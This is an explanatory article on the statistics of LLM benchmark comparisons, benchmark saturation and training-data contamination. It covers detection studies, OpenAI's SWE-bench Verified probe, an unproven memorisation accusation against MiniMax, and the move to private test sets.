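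Both models attempted the same 500 items, but the margin of 4.9 points is calculated as if they had attempted different ones. Items that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others, so if a test happens to contain many difficult bugs, both scores fall and the difference between them changes much less. A tester can remove this shared error by calculating the difference between the models on each item and then averaging those differences.

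Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, made such comparisons for very many pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the standard error of the difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. For two models near 81% on SWE-bench Verified, the margin of error on the difference therefore shrinks from 4.9 points to about 3.4.

The rule implies that two such models get different results on about 77 of the 500 items. The other 423 don't affect the comparison, because both models solve them or both fail. If the models are equally good, each of the 77 is like a coin toss, and in 95% of cases one model will lead by no more than 17 items, or 3.4 points. A lead of three items corresponds to a split of 40 to 37.

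On HumanEval, an older coding test with 164 problems, two models scoring near 50% must differ by 11 points to be told apart if each runs once and the tester compares only the totals. Comparing the results item by item reduces that gap to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4. Readers of launch announcements mostly can't do this, because the tables give only totals and not the result on each item.

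A benchmark's margin of error should usually account for the choice of questions, because people want to know how a model will do on other tasks. A company that buys a coding model, for example, needs it to fix the company's own bugs. Wang accepts an exception for the rare case in which people care only about the particular questions, such as a driving theory test whose questions are all published in advance. In that case, a model that solves three more questions is better at the test, and the only uncertainty comes from luck between runs.

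### A study of 60 benchmarks

A benchmark stops being useful for choosing between the best models when the gaps between their scores become smaller than the margin of error. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study for the machine-learning conference ICML, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often this has happened. They call a benchmark saturated if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest observed. If the models are indistinguishable but their scores could still rise, they call it stagnation.

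Their index compares the scores of the first- and fifth-ranked models on a leaderboard. R is the gap between the two scores divided by the standard error of that gap, and the index is exp(−R²). If the scores are equal, the index is 1. A gap of one standard error gives 0.37, and a gap of two gives 0.02. They count an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation.

The paper uses an unusual formula for the standard error, replacing the number of items n with its square root, so a test with 500 items counts as if it had about 22. Its benchmarks range from a few dozen items to hundreds of thousands, and the change was meant to keep the largest ones from dominating the results. But it also makes the error much larger than the usual formula does, by a factor of 4.7 for a 500-item test.

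The choice of sample size makes a large difference for MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems on which the top model scored 99.2% and the fifth 98.2%. With the square root of 500, the standard error of the gap is 3.4 points, R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92, which is very high saturation. With all 500 items, the standard error is 0.7 points, R is 1.4 and the index falls to 0.14, which is low. The study's labels would then be too lenient, because a gap of 1.4 standard errors is too small to separate two models by the ordinary 95% standard. But the square root can make the labels too harsh. A 500-item test can be rated "high" even when its first and fifth models are 2.8 standard errors apart, calculated with all 500 items, which most statisticians would call a clear difference.

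By this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. When the researchers used n instead of its square root, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same saturation category, out of five. The ranking is therefore fairly robust, but the finding that nearly half the benchmarks have high or very high saturation depends on using the square root.

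Benchmark age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. That trend was not statistically significant on its own and became more consistent only in a model that accounted for other properties. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that years of work against a fixed target bring the top scores closer together, though their data can't establish the cause. The result for size comes partly from how the index is calculated, since a larger test reduces the standard error and so lowers the index even if the models' scores stay the same.

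The researchers also looked for properties that might protect a benchmark from saturation. Benchmarks with open-ended answers held up no better than multiple-choice ones. Tests in several languages seemed to last longer, but they were also newer. Expert-written tests held up better than others of a similar age. Private test sets, a remedy that many benchmark makers favour, showed no measurable protection. But the sample had only four private benchmarks and 56 public ones, so even a substantial benefit could easily have gone unnoticed.

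### Four score histories

Four of the hardest tests in the early-2026 announcements show how quickly a benchmark can go from almost impossible to nearly solved. Several of the scores come from different items or a different set-up, as the last column shows.

| Benchmark | Score | Model | Date | Items and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24% | NVARC | 2025 | Competition with strict computing limits |
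| ARC-AGI-2 | 84.6% | Gemini 3 Deep Think | February 2026 | ARC Prize's test of commercial models |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | about 5% | Best at launch | July 2025 | Original 50 problems |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | 38.0% | GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | Before the correction of the problems |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | 97.6% | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Corrected set of 43 problems |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% | Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | Common prompt, no special harness |
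| ARC-AGI-3 | 30.2% | Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | ARC Prize's official test |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Standard harness |
| Humanity's Last Exam | about 38% | Best in the saturation study | about late 2025 | Calculated from the study's figures |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 48.4% | Gemini 3 Deep Think | February 2026 | No tools |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 58.7% | GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | With tools |

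The 24% score on ARC-AGI-2 came from an Nvidia team that won a 2025 competition with a small model of 4 billion parameters, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Nobody reached the 85% needed for the competition's grand prize. Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% a few months later, but it is a large commercial model and ran outside the competition's limits. The increase therefore reflects both better methods and far more computing power.

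Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose fastest relative to the benchmark's difficulty. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that the score at launch was about 5% and that Epoch AI has declared the tier saturated. GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of 43 problems, or 97.6%, which OpenAI rounds to 98% in its announcement. Epoch corrected the problem set in June, so the first and last scores are not strictly comparable, but no plausible correction explains a rise of more than 90 points.

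ARC-AGI-3 scores models partly on how few actions they take, so the 0.50% that Opus 4.6 scored when the benchmark launched is not the share of games it won. For each completed level, the scorers divide the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the model took, then square the result. A model that takes ten times as many actions as the human gets 1% for that level. Halving the number of actions quadruples the score, so steady progress in playing the games can look like a sudden leap.

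The later rise is still too large to be due to chance. ARC Prize reports the July score in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and the September score in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 32 points higher than Opus 5, and the margin of error on a difference between two such scores is at most about 18 points, given the test's 55 private games for commercial models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, with the same Standard harness as Astra. OpenAI's headline figure of 99.9% came from a different harness, so it doesn't belong in the same series.

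Humanity's Last Exam still separated the leading models clearly when Akhtar and colleagues examined it. They found a gap of 11.4 points between the first and fifth models and gave the benchmark an index of 0.22. The standard error they list implies a top score of about 38%. The March score of 58.7% is the highest of the three, but tools account for an unknown part of the increase.

### Mastery or a blunt instrument

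A tie among the best models can be a good sign. If the test is sound and they solve nearly all of it, they have mastered what it covers, and little is left to measure. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the clearest case. Its problems have definite answers, Epoch kept most of them private, and Astra later solved the last one no AI had solved.

LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions, had a saturation index of 0.99 because its top five models were within 1.1 points of each other. But they scored only about 79%, so about a fifth of the test was still unsolved. The index can't distinguish closely grouped scores from mastery, because its formula contains only the gap and its error. The definition of saturation requires scores near a ceiling, but the researchers used the best score so far as the ceiling, which the leading model always reaches.

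Such a tie can end quickly, as it did on SWE-bench Verified. For the four models between 80.2% and 80.8%, the index is above 0.99. Adding Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic reported at 87.6% in April, lowers it to 0.63, or moderate saturation. Opus 4.7's lead of 6.8 points over Opus 4.6 is larger than the margin of error, so the benchmark could still detect a big improvement, but it couldn't rank four models that differed by less than about 17 items. Those four were far apart on the Apex mathematics problems, so their tie on coding repairs was no evidence that they were equally capable in general.

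Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in slides for the ICML conference, say the worst case is saturation on a test with known validity problems, because it creates false confidence that the question of ability is settled. ARC Prize thinks something close to this happened with its first two puzzle tests. The official puzzles were private, but they closely resembled the public ones. A developer could have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that succeeded. The model would then have had extensive practice for the test without seeing any official puzzle.

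The foundation's evidence is a line of Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning that referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. ARC puzzles use those numbers for these colours, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code. This is good evidence that the model knew the format, but only weak evidence of how much of its score came from practice. In March, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 0.40% on ARC-AGI-3, though that test also requires exploration and planning, which the grid puzzles did not. The foundation deliberately made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones.

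## Test questions in the training data

ARC Prize suspected that Gemini 3 Deep Think had been trained on puzzles much like the official ones. A model has an even bigger advantage if its training data included the official items. This contamination can happen without cheating, because developers train language models on text from across the web, where many benchmarks are available with their answers.

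### How test items reach a model

Benchmark makers often publish their test files on GitHub or similar sites, and programs that collect training data from the web copy them. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists other routes into the training data: blog posts about the test items, teaching materials, worked solutions, and the collections of example questions and answers that developers use in later stages of training. Some people include test items deliberately to get a higher score. A paraphrased or translated item can raise a score as much as an exact copy, because the problem and its answer stay the same.

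Test questions can end up in training data even if nobody copies the benchmark. The bugs in SWE-bench come from public software projects, so training data that includes a recent version of the web framework Django probably contains the human fixes for many of the Django bugs in the test. *Benchmark Contamination*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, lists scientific papers and university exams as other public sources of test questions.

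Test items can also end up in the smaller datasets that developers use after the main training run. Olmo 3 is an open model whose training data anyone can inspect. Its developers filtered that data for test items, but *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) found at least 49.5% of the logic-puzzle test ZebraLogic word for word in one of the later datasets. The Olmo team had reported scores on that test, and has since fixed the error. Outsiders can't run the same check on GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, because their developers don't release the training data.

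Developers now also use models to write training examples, often by rewording existing material, and some of these examples are very close to test items. Spiesberger and colleagues call a training example a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. One item in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and Olmo's data contains a function that does this with different names and a different method. The researchers searched 1% of the main training data and all of the later datasets, and found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP item and for 75.9% of the problems in a test from the programming contest site CodeForces. But flattening a list is a standard exercise, and the web would contain many solutions even if MBPP did not exist. Human programmers learn from such examples too, so it is debatable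 whether all semantic duplicates should count as contamination.

### Ways to detect it

A developer can search the training data for word sequences from the test. OpenAI's filter looked for shared runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. These filters catch copied questions but miss reworded ones. When Spiesberger and colleagues applied published filters to the semantic duplicates they had found, the best filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. Together, the filters removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

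Benchmark makers can also put a unique, meaningless marker (a "canary string") in their files. Developers can then discard any page that contains it. If a model writes out the marker, it has almost certainly trained on such a page. The marker doesn't help with copies that omit it or with the public sources the questions came from.

Outsiders usually have only the finished model, so they check whether it has seen a test question by asking it to fill in a missing part. They might remove the second half of the question, or hide one of the wrong options if it is multiple-choice. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites an experiment in which some commercial models correctly guessed the hidden wrong options, which is hard to do without having seen the question. Completing the second half of a question is weaker evidence, because the first half may give it away.

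*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a stricter version of this test. The researchers gave four base models (models not yet trained to act as assistants) some solved examples and a question, then let them keep writing after the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered problem 66 of the coding test HumanEval, then wrote out the next four problems in order, with their reference solutions and even a misspelling, "examble". Across all its outputs, it reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval and 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% and 0.8%. Such a match is very strong evidence that a model has seen the test, but a model can benefit from having seen a question without being able to recite it.

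Testers can also compare a model's scores on items published before and after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends, but the newer items may be harder. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, report that GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified but 17.3% of 110 similar items created after its release. Some of that gap might come from contamination, but the two scores alone aren't enough to determine how much.

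Comparing older models with newer ones is no easier. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, examined results for 12 models and 11 benchmarks. For nine of the benchmarks, every model was recent enough to have seen the questions.

A better comparison uses new items written to match the old ones in style and difficulty. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues wrote GSM1k to match GSM8K in this way. If the two sets are equally hard, a model that does much worse on the new one has probably memorised some of the original. Xiao and Cheng found a case where the two sets were not equally hard. Rewording the items of HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, lowered the scores of uncontaminated models by about 21 points, as much as it lowered those of deliberately contaminated ones. Reworded items also failed to expose models that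 had trained on the rewordings, but completely new items exposed them.

A review of 55 studies, cited in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, concluded that no detection method is consistently reliable across types of contamination, stages of training and levels of access to the model. A developer's statement that it found no contamination is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

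### OpenAI's probe of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI became suspicious of SWE-bench Verified after GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that the company had judged almost impossible. In one Django item, the hidden tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the bug report does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning stated that `edit_only` had been added to Django around version 4.1 or 4.2, and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. The test is faulty because it rejects a sensible fix that lacks the parameter. A model that has memorised Django's history can still pass, so contamination helps most on an unfair test like this one.

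OpenAI then ran a systematic search, which it describes in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every item for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the bug report, the reference solution and the hidden tests, and it could change its approach after each reply. A second model judged how much new detail each reply contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away, and staff reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

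All three models reproduced fixes or item text for some tasks. Gemini received only an item's ID and wrote out details of the bug report and the fix, including the line numbers. The fix changes one symbol in a pattern so that usernames can't end in a line break. GPT-5.2-Chat received part of a bug report about missing usernames and produced the exact new condition, including a check for a missing password that was not in the hint. Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code that a fix had deleted from the astronomy library Astropy. Every model gets the old code containing those lines during the test, so remembering them is useful only for knowing which lines to delete.

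These examples prove exposure during training, because nobody could guess line numbers from an ID, but they don't show how many points the exposure added. OpenAI did not publish the number of exposed items, and its examples were the strongest results of a search by a questioner who knew the answers. A model may also have memorized a fix that it could have worked out anyway. The 31 nearly impossible items would account for 6.2 points of GPT-5.2's score if it solved all of them from memory alone, but OpenAI showed the reasoning for only one, and memory might have helped on ordinary items too. OpenAI concludes that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure during training, which may be true, but the probe did not measure this.

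Chen and colleagues counted exposed items. Human experts showed each bug report to a model piece by piece, without giving it the code, and noted any correct details it had not been shown. Every model they tested gave such details for more than 65% of items, and recalled parts of the fix or the tests for more than 18%. The 18% figure is stronger evidence that the items were in the training data, because a good programmer could guess some file names from a bug report.

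OpenAI's search found rarer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, where no model produced a complete fix word for word. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, stated rules from the hidden tests of a newer benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, while working on 9 of 63 tasks, although neither its instructions nor its tools' output contained them. Its predecessor did so on one task. An automatic judge made these counts, and some of the rules may have been guesses. For example, one task's hidden tests check the vocal ranges in a chorale, which a model could know from music textbooks.

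### How many points contamination adds

Researchers can measure the effect most directly by deliberately training a model on test items. Xiao and Cheng used results from versions of Llama-2-7B, an older open model, that other researchers had trained this way. These models scored an average of 18.7 points higher on the original items than on reworded ones, after a correction for the difference in difficulty. With only one training pass over the items, the advantage was 6.2 points.

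*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller gain. The researchers used worked examples to teach a model with 7 billion parameters to reason step by step. When these examples included half the questions from each of six benchmarks, the model's average score was 8.8 points higher than with clean examples alone.

Semantic duplicates can raise scores even on items that have no duplicate in the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP item. They added duplicates at that rate for half of MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. In all three models they tried, scores on the other half were 10 to 11 points higher than after training on clean data. For Olmo 3, about half of that gap arose because the version trained on clean data got worse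 during training. Semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, but duplicates of MBPP items also raised scores on HumanEval by almost 12 points. That gain looks more like real learning than memorisation.

The timing of a leak affects how much of it a model retains. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on data that included up to 3,162 copies of the maths test MATH. Ten copies had almost no effect on the share of problems solved, while about 100 copies brought the models close to a perfect score. Scores fell to about zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. Training on more fresh text weakened the effect. These models had at most 344 million parameters and could not do the maths, so they could only answer from memory. Leaked questions would raise the score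 less for a frontier model that can already solve most of the problems.

*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) suggests that a model can forget even test questions it saw 144 times if it trains on enough clean data. This took five times as much data as a common rule recommends for a model of its size. A replication in *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also found forgetting, but 144 repetitions still had some effect.

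The effect of a leak late in training has less time to fade, and further training can make the leak harder to detect. Wang and colleagues trained a model on contaminated examples and then used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises problems and is rewarded for correct answers. After practice on clean problems, the contaminated model still scored 5.0 points higher than an uncontaminated one with the same practice, but contamination detectors became less accurate. Many detectors rely on how confidently a model predicts the words of an answer, and after reinforcement learning the model was about equally confident on items it had seen and items it hadn't. When the researchers instead contaminated a reasoning model as the last step of training, most detectors did about as well as guessing.

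### Whether rankings survive

If contamination raised every model's score equally, the ranking would stay the same. Xiao and Cheng compared rankings of 47 public models on original and reworded items from four benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.997, where 1 means an identical order, and no model moved more than three places. This supports Moritz Hardt's view that rankings are more reliable than scores.

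But the 47 models were older, from families such as Falcon, Llama-2 and Llama-3, and they differed so widely in ability that a few points would rarely change their order. Even a small difference in contamination could reorder the four models that nearly tied on SWE-bench Verified in early 2026.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gives an example of how much leaked test questions could change a ranking. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base had the highest average of four base models on 20 benchmarks, at 85.2%. When the researchers marked every leaked item as wrong, its average dropped to 68.6%, the lowest of the four, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. This adjustment gives an upper limit on the effect of the leaks they detected, because it assumes that a model would have failed every leaked item if it hadn't seen it before. On HumanEval, it reduces ERNIE's score from 100% to 3.7%, which is implausibly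 low for a modern model.

### Disguised and altered items

Defenders of high scores reply that frontier models also do well on items they can't have seen. For example, GPT-6 Astra's high scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3 came mostly from private items, so memorised answers can't explain them. But a very capable model can still have an inflated score on a public test.

Researchers can estimate that inflation by changing familiar test questions and seeing how much of the score remains. Chen and colleagues disguised the code in SWE-bench Verified without changing what it does. They renamed files and functions, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`, reordered functions, and rewrote the code near each bug. They also reworded the bug reports. MaxxBench changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 tasks from the coding test DeepSWE. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*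 reports two models' results on both the original and the changed tasks.

| Model | Test | Original | Changed | Drop | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SWE-bench Verified | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 points | 92% |
| GPT-5.1 | SWE-bench Verified | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 points | 81% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | SWE-bench Verified | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 points | 76% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | SWE-bench Verified, the 300 items with the strongest signs of leakage | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 points | 75% |
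| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSWE and MaxxBench | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points | 82% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | DeepSWE and MaxxBench | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points | 81% |

The models kept between 75% and 92% of their scores, so most of their performance did not depend on the familiar version of the questions. But the drops are much larger than the gaps between leading models in launch tables.

Contamination explains only part of each drop. On SWE-bench Verified, renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points in the three models that Chen and colleagues tested on the full set, while rewording the bug reports did not lower the scores of two of them. Familiarity with the projects therefore mattered more than familiarity with the text of the items. On one Django bug, an agent reached the same fix in both versions but took 217 actions in the altered version, compared with 37 in the original. A programmer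 with years of Django experience would also slow down if someone changed all the names, and that experience is an advantage at work. MaxxBench changes the tasks themselves, so some of its versions may be harder than the originals.

As a check, Chen and colleagues disguised the 110 newer items in the same way. GPT-5.4-mini solved the same number, 19 (17.27%), with and without the disguise, which suggests that the disguise does not make items harder in general. But 19 solved items from one model are too few to rule out a drop of several points.

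Developers can run checks of this kind on their own models. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had a model compare each of Mythos's SWE-bench fixes with the reference solution and estimate the probability that the fix was memorised. *Section 6*, another summary of the system card, says that Mythos kept its lead wherever Anthropic set the cutoff for removing suspicious items. Anthropic left out MMMU-Pro because it could not resolve its concerns about contamination.

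Claude Opus 4.7, also from April, scored 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro, against 58.6% for GPT-5.5. The blog post *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* quotes a footnote in which Anthropic says that it found signs of memorisation on some items, and that Opus 4.7's lead over Opus 4.6 holds when those items are excluded. Anthropic does not say there whether the 5.7-point lead over GPT-5.5 also holds, and outsiders can't check because Anthropic did not identify the items.

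## Secret and refreshed test sets

Once a model has trained on public test questions, nobody can say exactly how much that raised its score. Benchmark makers therefore try to prevent contamination by keeping questions or answers secret, or by regularly replacing the questions.

### Withholding questions or answers

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, keeps most of its questions secret. It launched with 6,000, of which only about 600 are public, TecnoAndroid reports. An AI agent wrote the questions from academic and industrial sources, and they cover 42 topics, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* (2025). A model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and gets nothing for declining to answer.

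A benchmark can also publish its questions and withhold only the answers. This is weaker protection, because a developer can hire experts to solve the questions and then train on their solutions.

ARC Prize keeps two secret sets of puzzles for ARC-AGI-2. Competition entrants submit programs that run offline, so the foundation can test them on a fully private set that no outside company sees. Commercial models run on their developers' servers, so the foundation tests them on a separate set, which it calls "semi-private" because every test sends the puzzles to the model's developer.

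### Replacing the questions

LiveCodeBench, a programming test, takes new problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and CodeForces, according to ZeroEval, a site that lists benchmark results. Each problem has a date, so a tester can score a model only on problems published after its training cutoff.

Artificial Analysis dropped LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 and MMLU-Pro from its combined index in version 4.0, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The company now lists all three as legacy tests. New contest problems prevent models from copying answers they have already seen, but the problems don't get harder as models improve.

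Other projects apply the same idea. LiveBench covers several subjects, and its makers delay publishing their newest questions. MathArena, from ETH Zurich, tests models on mathematics contests soon after they take place. SWE-rebench, from the cloud company Nebius, automatically collects recent bugs from GitHub and flags results where the fix might have been in a model's training data.

New questions arrive slowly, so each batch tends to be small. If two models each solve about half of 50 new bugs, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 20 points. Batches also vary in difficulty, so if one model scores 60% on the March batch and a newer one scores 55% on the June batch, the newer model isn't necessarily worse. To compare them, a tester has to run both on the same batch, which is impossible if the developer has withdrawn the older model.

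A Chinese blogger known as 猫老板 ("Boss Cat") runs a private benchmark called 致知 (Zhizhi). He adds new questions every month but keeps some of the old ones, so he can compare a model's results on both. In October 2026, one such comparison contributed to an accusation against the Chinese AI company MiniMax.

### The accusation against MiniMax

MiniMax's M3.1 Flash, a cheap model released on 19 October, scored 42 on the Artificial Analysis index, 13 points more than the company's M3 from June. Its accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose from 16.7% to 56.2%, according to TMTPost's *MiniMax的低价攻势，撞上“背题”疑云* (October 2026), which covers suspicions that the model had memorised test answers. For comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released the same week, improved on its predecessor by 3.4 points.

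Another blogger, Binkg, suggested that MiniMax had collected the secret questions while Artificial Analysis was testing M3. According to TecnoAndroid, M3 became available through MiniMax's servers on 1 June, Artificial Analysis published its results on 4 June, and MiniMax released the weights only on 12 June. Artificial Analysis therefore had to send its questions to MiniMax's servers, where the company could in principle have picked them out of other traffic and saved them for training.

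Binkg then altered one of the public questions. The original asks which long-term planning method forecasts needs such as the number, location and size of new factories, and the answer is resource requirements planning. He changed "long-term" to "medium-term" and replaced the factories with the labour, equipment and capacity needed for a master production schedule, which makes rough-cut capacity planning the correct answer. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon gave the new correct answer, but M3.1 Flash gave the original one.

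TMTPost repeated the experiment and got the same wrong answer from M3.1 Flash in English. When its testers translated the altered question into Chinese and opened a new conversation, the model got it right. The model may have memorised the English question or confused two similar terms. Because this question was public, even proof of memorisation wouldn't show that MiniMax had collected the secret ones.

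The jump in the score is stronger evidence, but part of it has an innocent explanation. A model that stops declining questions will get more of them right even if it has learned nothing new. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in June that M3 attempted only 30.9% of the questions and got 15.0% of all questions right, which is 49% of those it attempted. M3.1 Flash got 56.2% right, and 92.8% of the remainder were wrong answers, so it attempted about 97%.

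M3.1 Flash must also have learned many more of the facts, from ordinary training data or from leaked questions, because answering more questions can't explain the whole jump. To reach 56.2% just by attempting 97% of the questions, M3 would have needed to get more than 60% of the extra ones right. That is implausible, since it had declined those questions and got only 49% right when it chose to answer. The public questions can't explain the jump either, because they made up only a tenth of the original set and could have added at most about ten points.

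A score of 56% is high but not extraordinary. Artificial Analysis lists the same accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the most accurate model in early 2026, and TMTPost reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash scored within 1.6 points of M3.1 Flash. The questions sent to MiniMax's servers would have come without answers, so the company would have had to find thousands of answers itself. A model trained on them might be expected to get more than 56% right.

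猫老板 reported that M3.1 Flash got nearly full marks on his old questions and almost none on his new ones. It used about 10,000 tokens on some of the hard questions it solved, compared with an average of more than 40,000, as if it already had the answers. This fits Binkg's theory well, since the old questions were private too. But the new questions may have been harder, and TMTPost doesn't give the number of questions or other models' results on them. On a separate data analysis test from the software company Plotly and researchers at the Mila institute, M3.1 Flash solved 41 of 43 problems, the same number as Claude Opus 5.5.

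The accusation is unproven, as nobody has produced server logs or training records. Neither TMTPost nor TecnoAndroid reports a reply from MiniMax or Artificial Analysis. MiniMax released the weights of M3.1 Flash on 23 October (数智奔流, 2026), so researchers can now test the model on their own computers without sending MiniMax any questions, but they still can't inspect its training data. Artificial Analysis has continued to rank the company's models, including MiniMax-M4, a closed model from December.

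### Whether a promise not to keep the questions is enough

Testers can ask a provider not to store their questions, and some services offer a "zero data retention" setting for this. HD Moore, a researcher at the security company Dragos, tested such promises by sending nearly two million requests to AI services between July and November 2026. Each contained a unique secret, such as a web address that nobody else knew. If someone later opened the address, Moore knew which request had leaked.

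UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* reports that a Chinese AI laboratory's systems opened the secret addresses from more than half of the requests sent to its models, and from about two-thirds of the requests marked as not to be stored. Techno-Science's *Geheimnisse, die KI anvertraut wurden, von Unbekannten ausgenutzt* describes one address that someone in China opened 24 days after Moore sent it. That is too late for a check made while answering the request.

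UA.News does not name the laboratory. Root.cz's *Výzkumník posílal AI přihlašovací informace a pak kontroloval jejich zneužití*, a second-hand Czech summary with few details, names MiniMax as the provider in two cases of misuse. Neither account mentions benchmarks, and opening a web address is not the same as training on a test question. Still, the study shows that a privacy setting alone can't guarantee that a test stays secret.

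### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

OpenAI had access to FrontierMath's questions by agreement. In December 2024, it announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Around the same time, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

Epoch said in January 2025 that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and had access to most of them and their solutions. Epoch's contract had prevented it from revealing this until around the launch of o3, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known. Epoch acknowledged that it should have been more open. It said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch would keep a holdout set of about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not have.

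There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement. But a developer can benefit from the problems without training on them, for example by testing several versions of a model on them and releasing the one that scores best. OpenAI's rivals could not do this, so FrontierMath is less reliable for comparing OpenAI's models with theirs than for comparing the rivals' models with each other.

A model that had learned the solutions to the other problems should do worse on the held-out ones, so comparing its scores on the two sets is a useful check. With only 50 held-out problems, the check can detect only a large advantage. If a model solves about half of the problems, the 95% margin of error on the difference between its scores on the 50 held-out problems and the 250 others is about 15 percentage points.

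The check is much stronger when a model solves nearly every problem. GPT-6 Astra failed only one of the 43 corrected problems in Tier 4, so it can't have failed more than one held-out problem. OpenAI's access therefore gives much more reason to doubt the small differences between models in early 2026 than to doubt Astra's result.

### An index moves to private tests

On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 5 of its Intelligence Index, which combines a model's results on nine benchmarks. Tests with private questions or withheld answers now make up 60% of the weight, a majority for the first time. The company also removed the public questions from the scored part of AA-Omniscience, added new questions and corrected faulty ones.

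Open-weight models fell further behind. In version 4.3 of the index, the best of them was 3 points behind the leader. In version 5, Claude Opus 5.5 leads Kimi K3.1 Pro by 12 points, 58 to 46, and Kimi's developer had not yet released the weights when Artificial Analysis published the figures. The best models with released weights scored 32. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had scored 45 on the old index, according to TMTPost.

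The scores that Artificial Analysis published don't show the gap to be widest on the private tests. It should be widest there if developers of open-weight models produced this pattern by training more heavily for public benchmarks than their rivals, because that advantage would disappear on questions the models hadn't seen.

| Benchmark | Marked private | Best proprietary model | Open-weight model | Gap |
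|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Yes | Claude Opus 5.5, 46% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 28% | 18 points |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Yes | GPT-6 Astra, 72% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 45% | 27 points |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | No | GPT-6 Astra, 63% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 34% | 29 points |
| HLE-Diamond | No | Claude Opus 5.5, 68% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 37% | 31 points |

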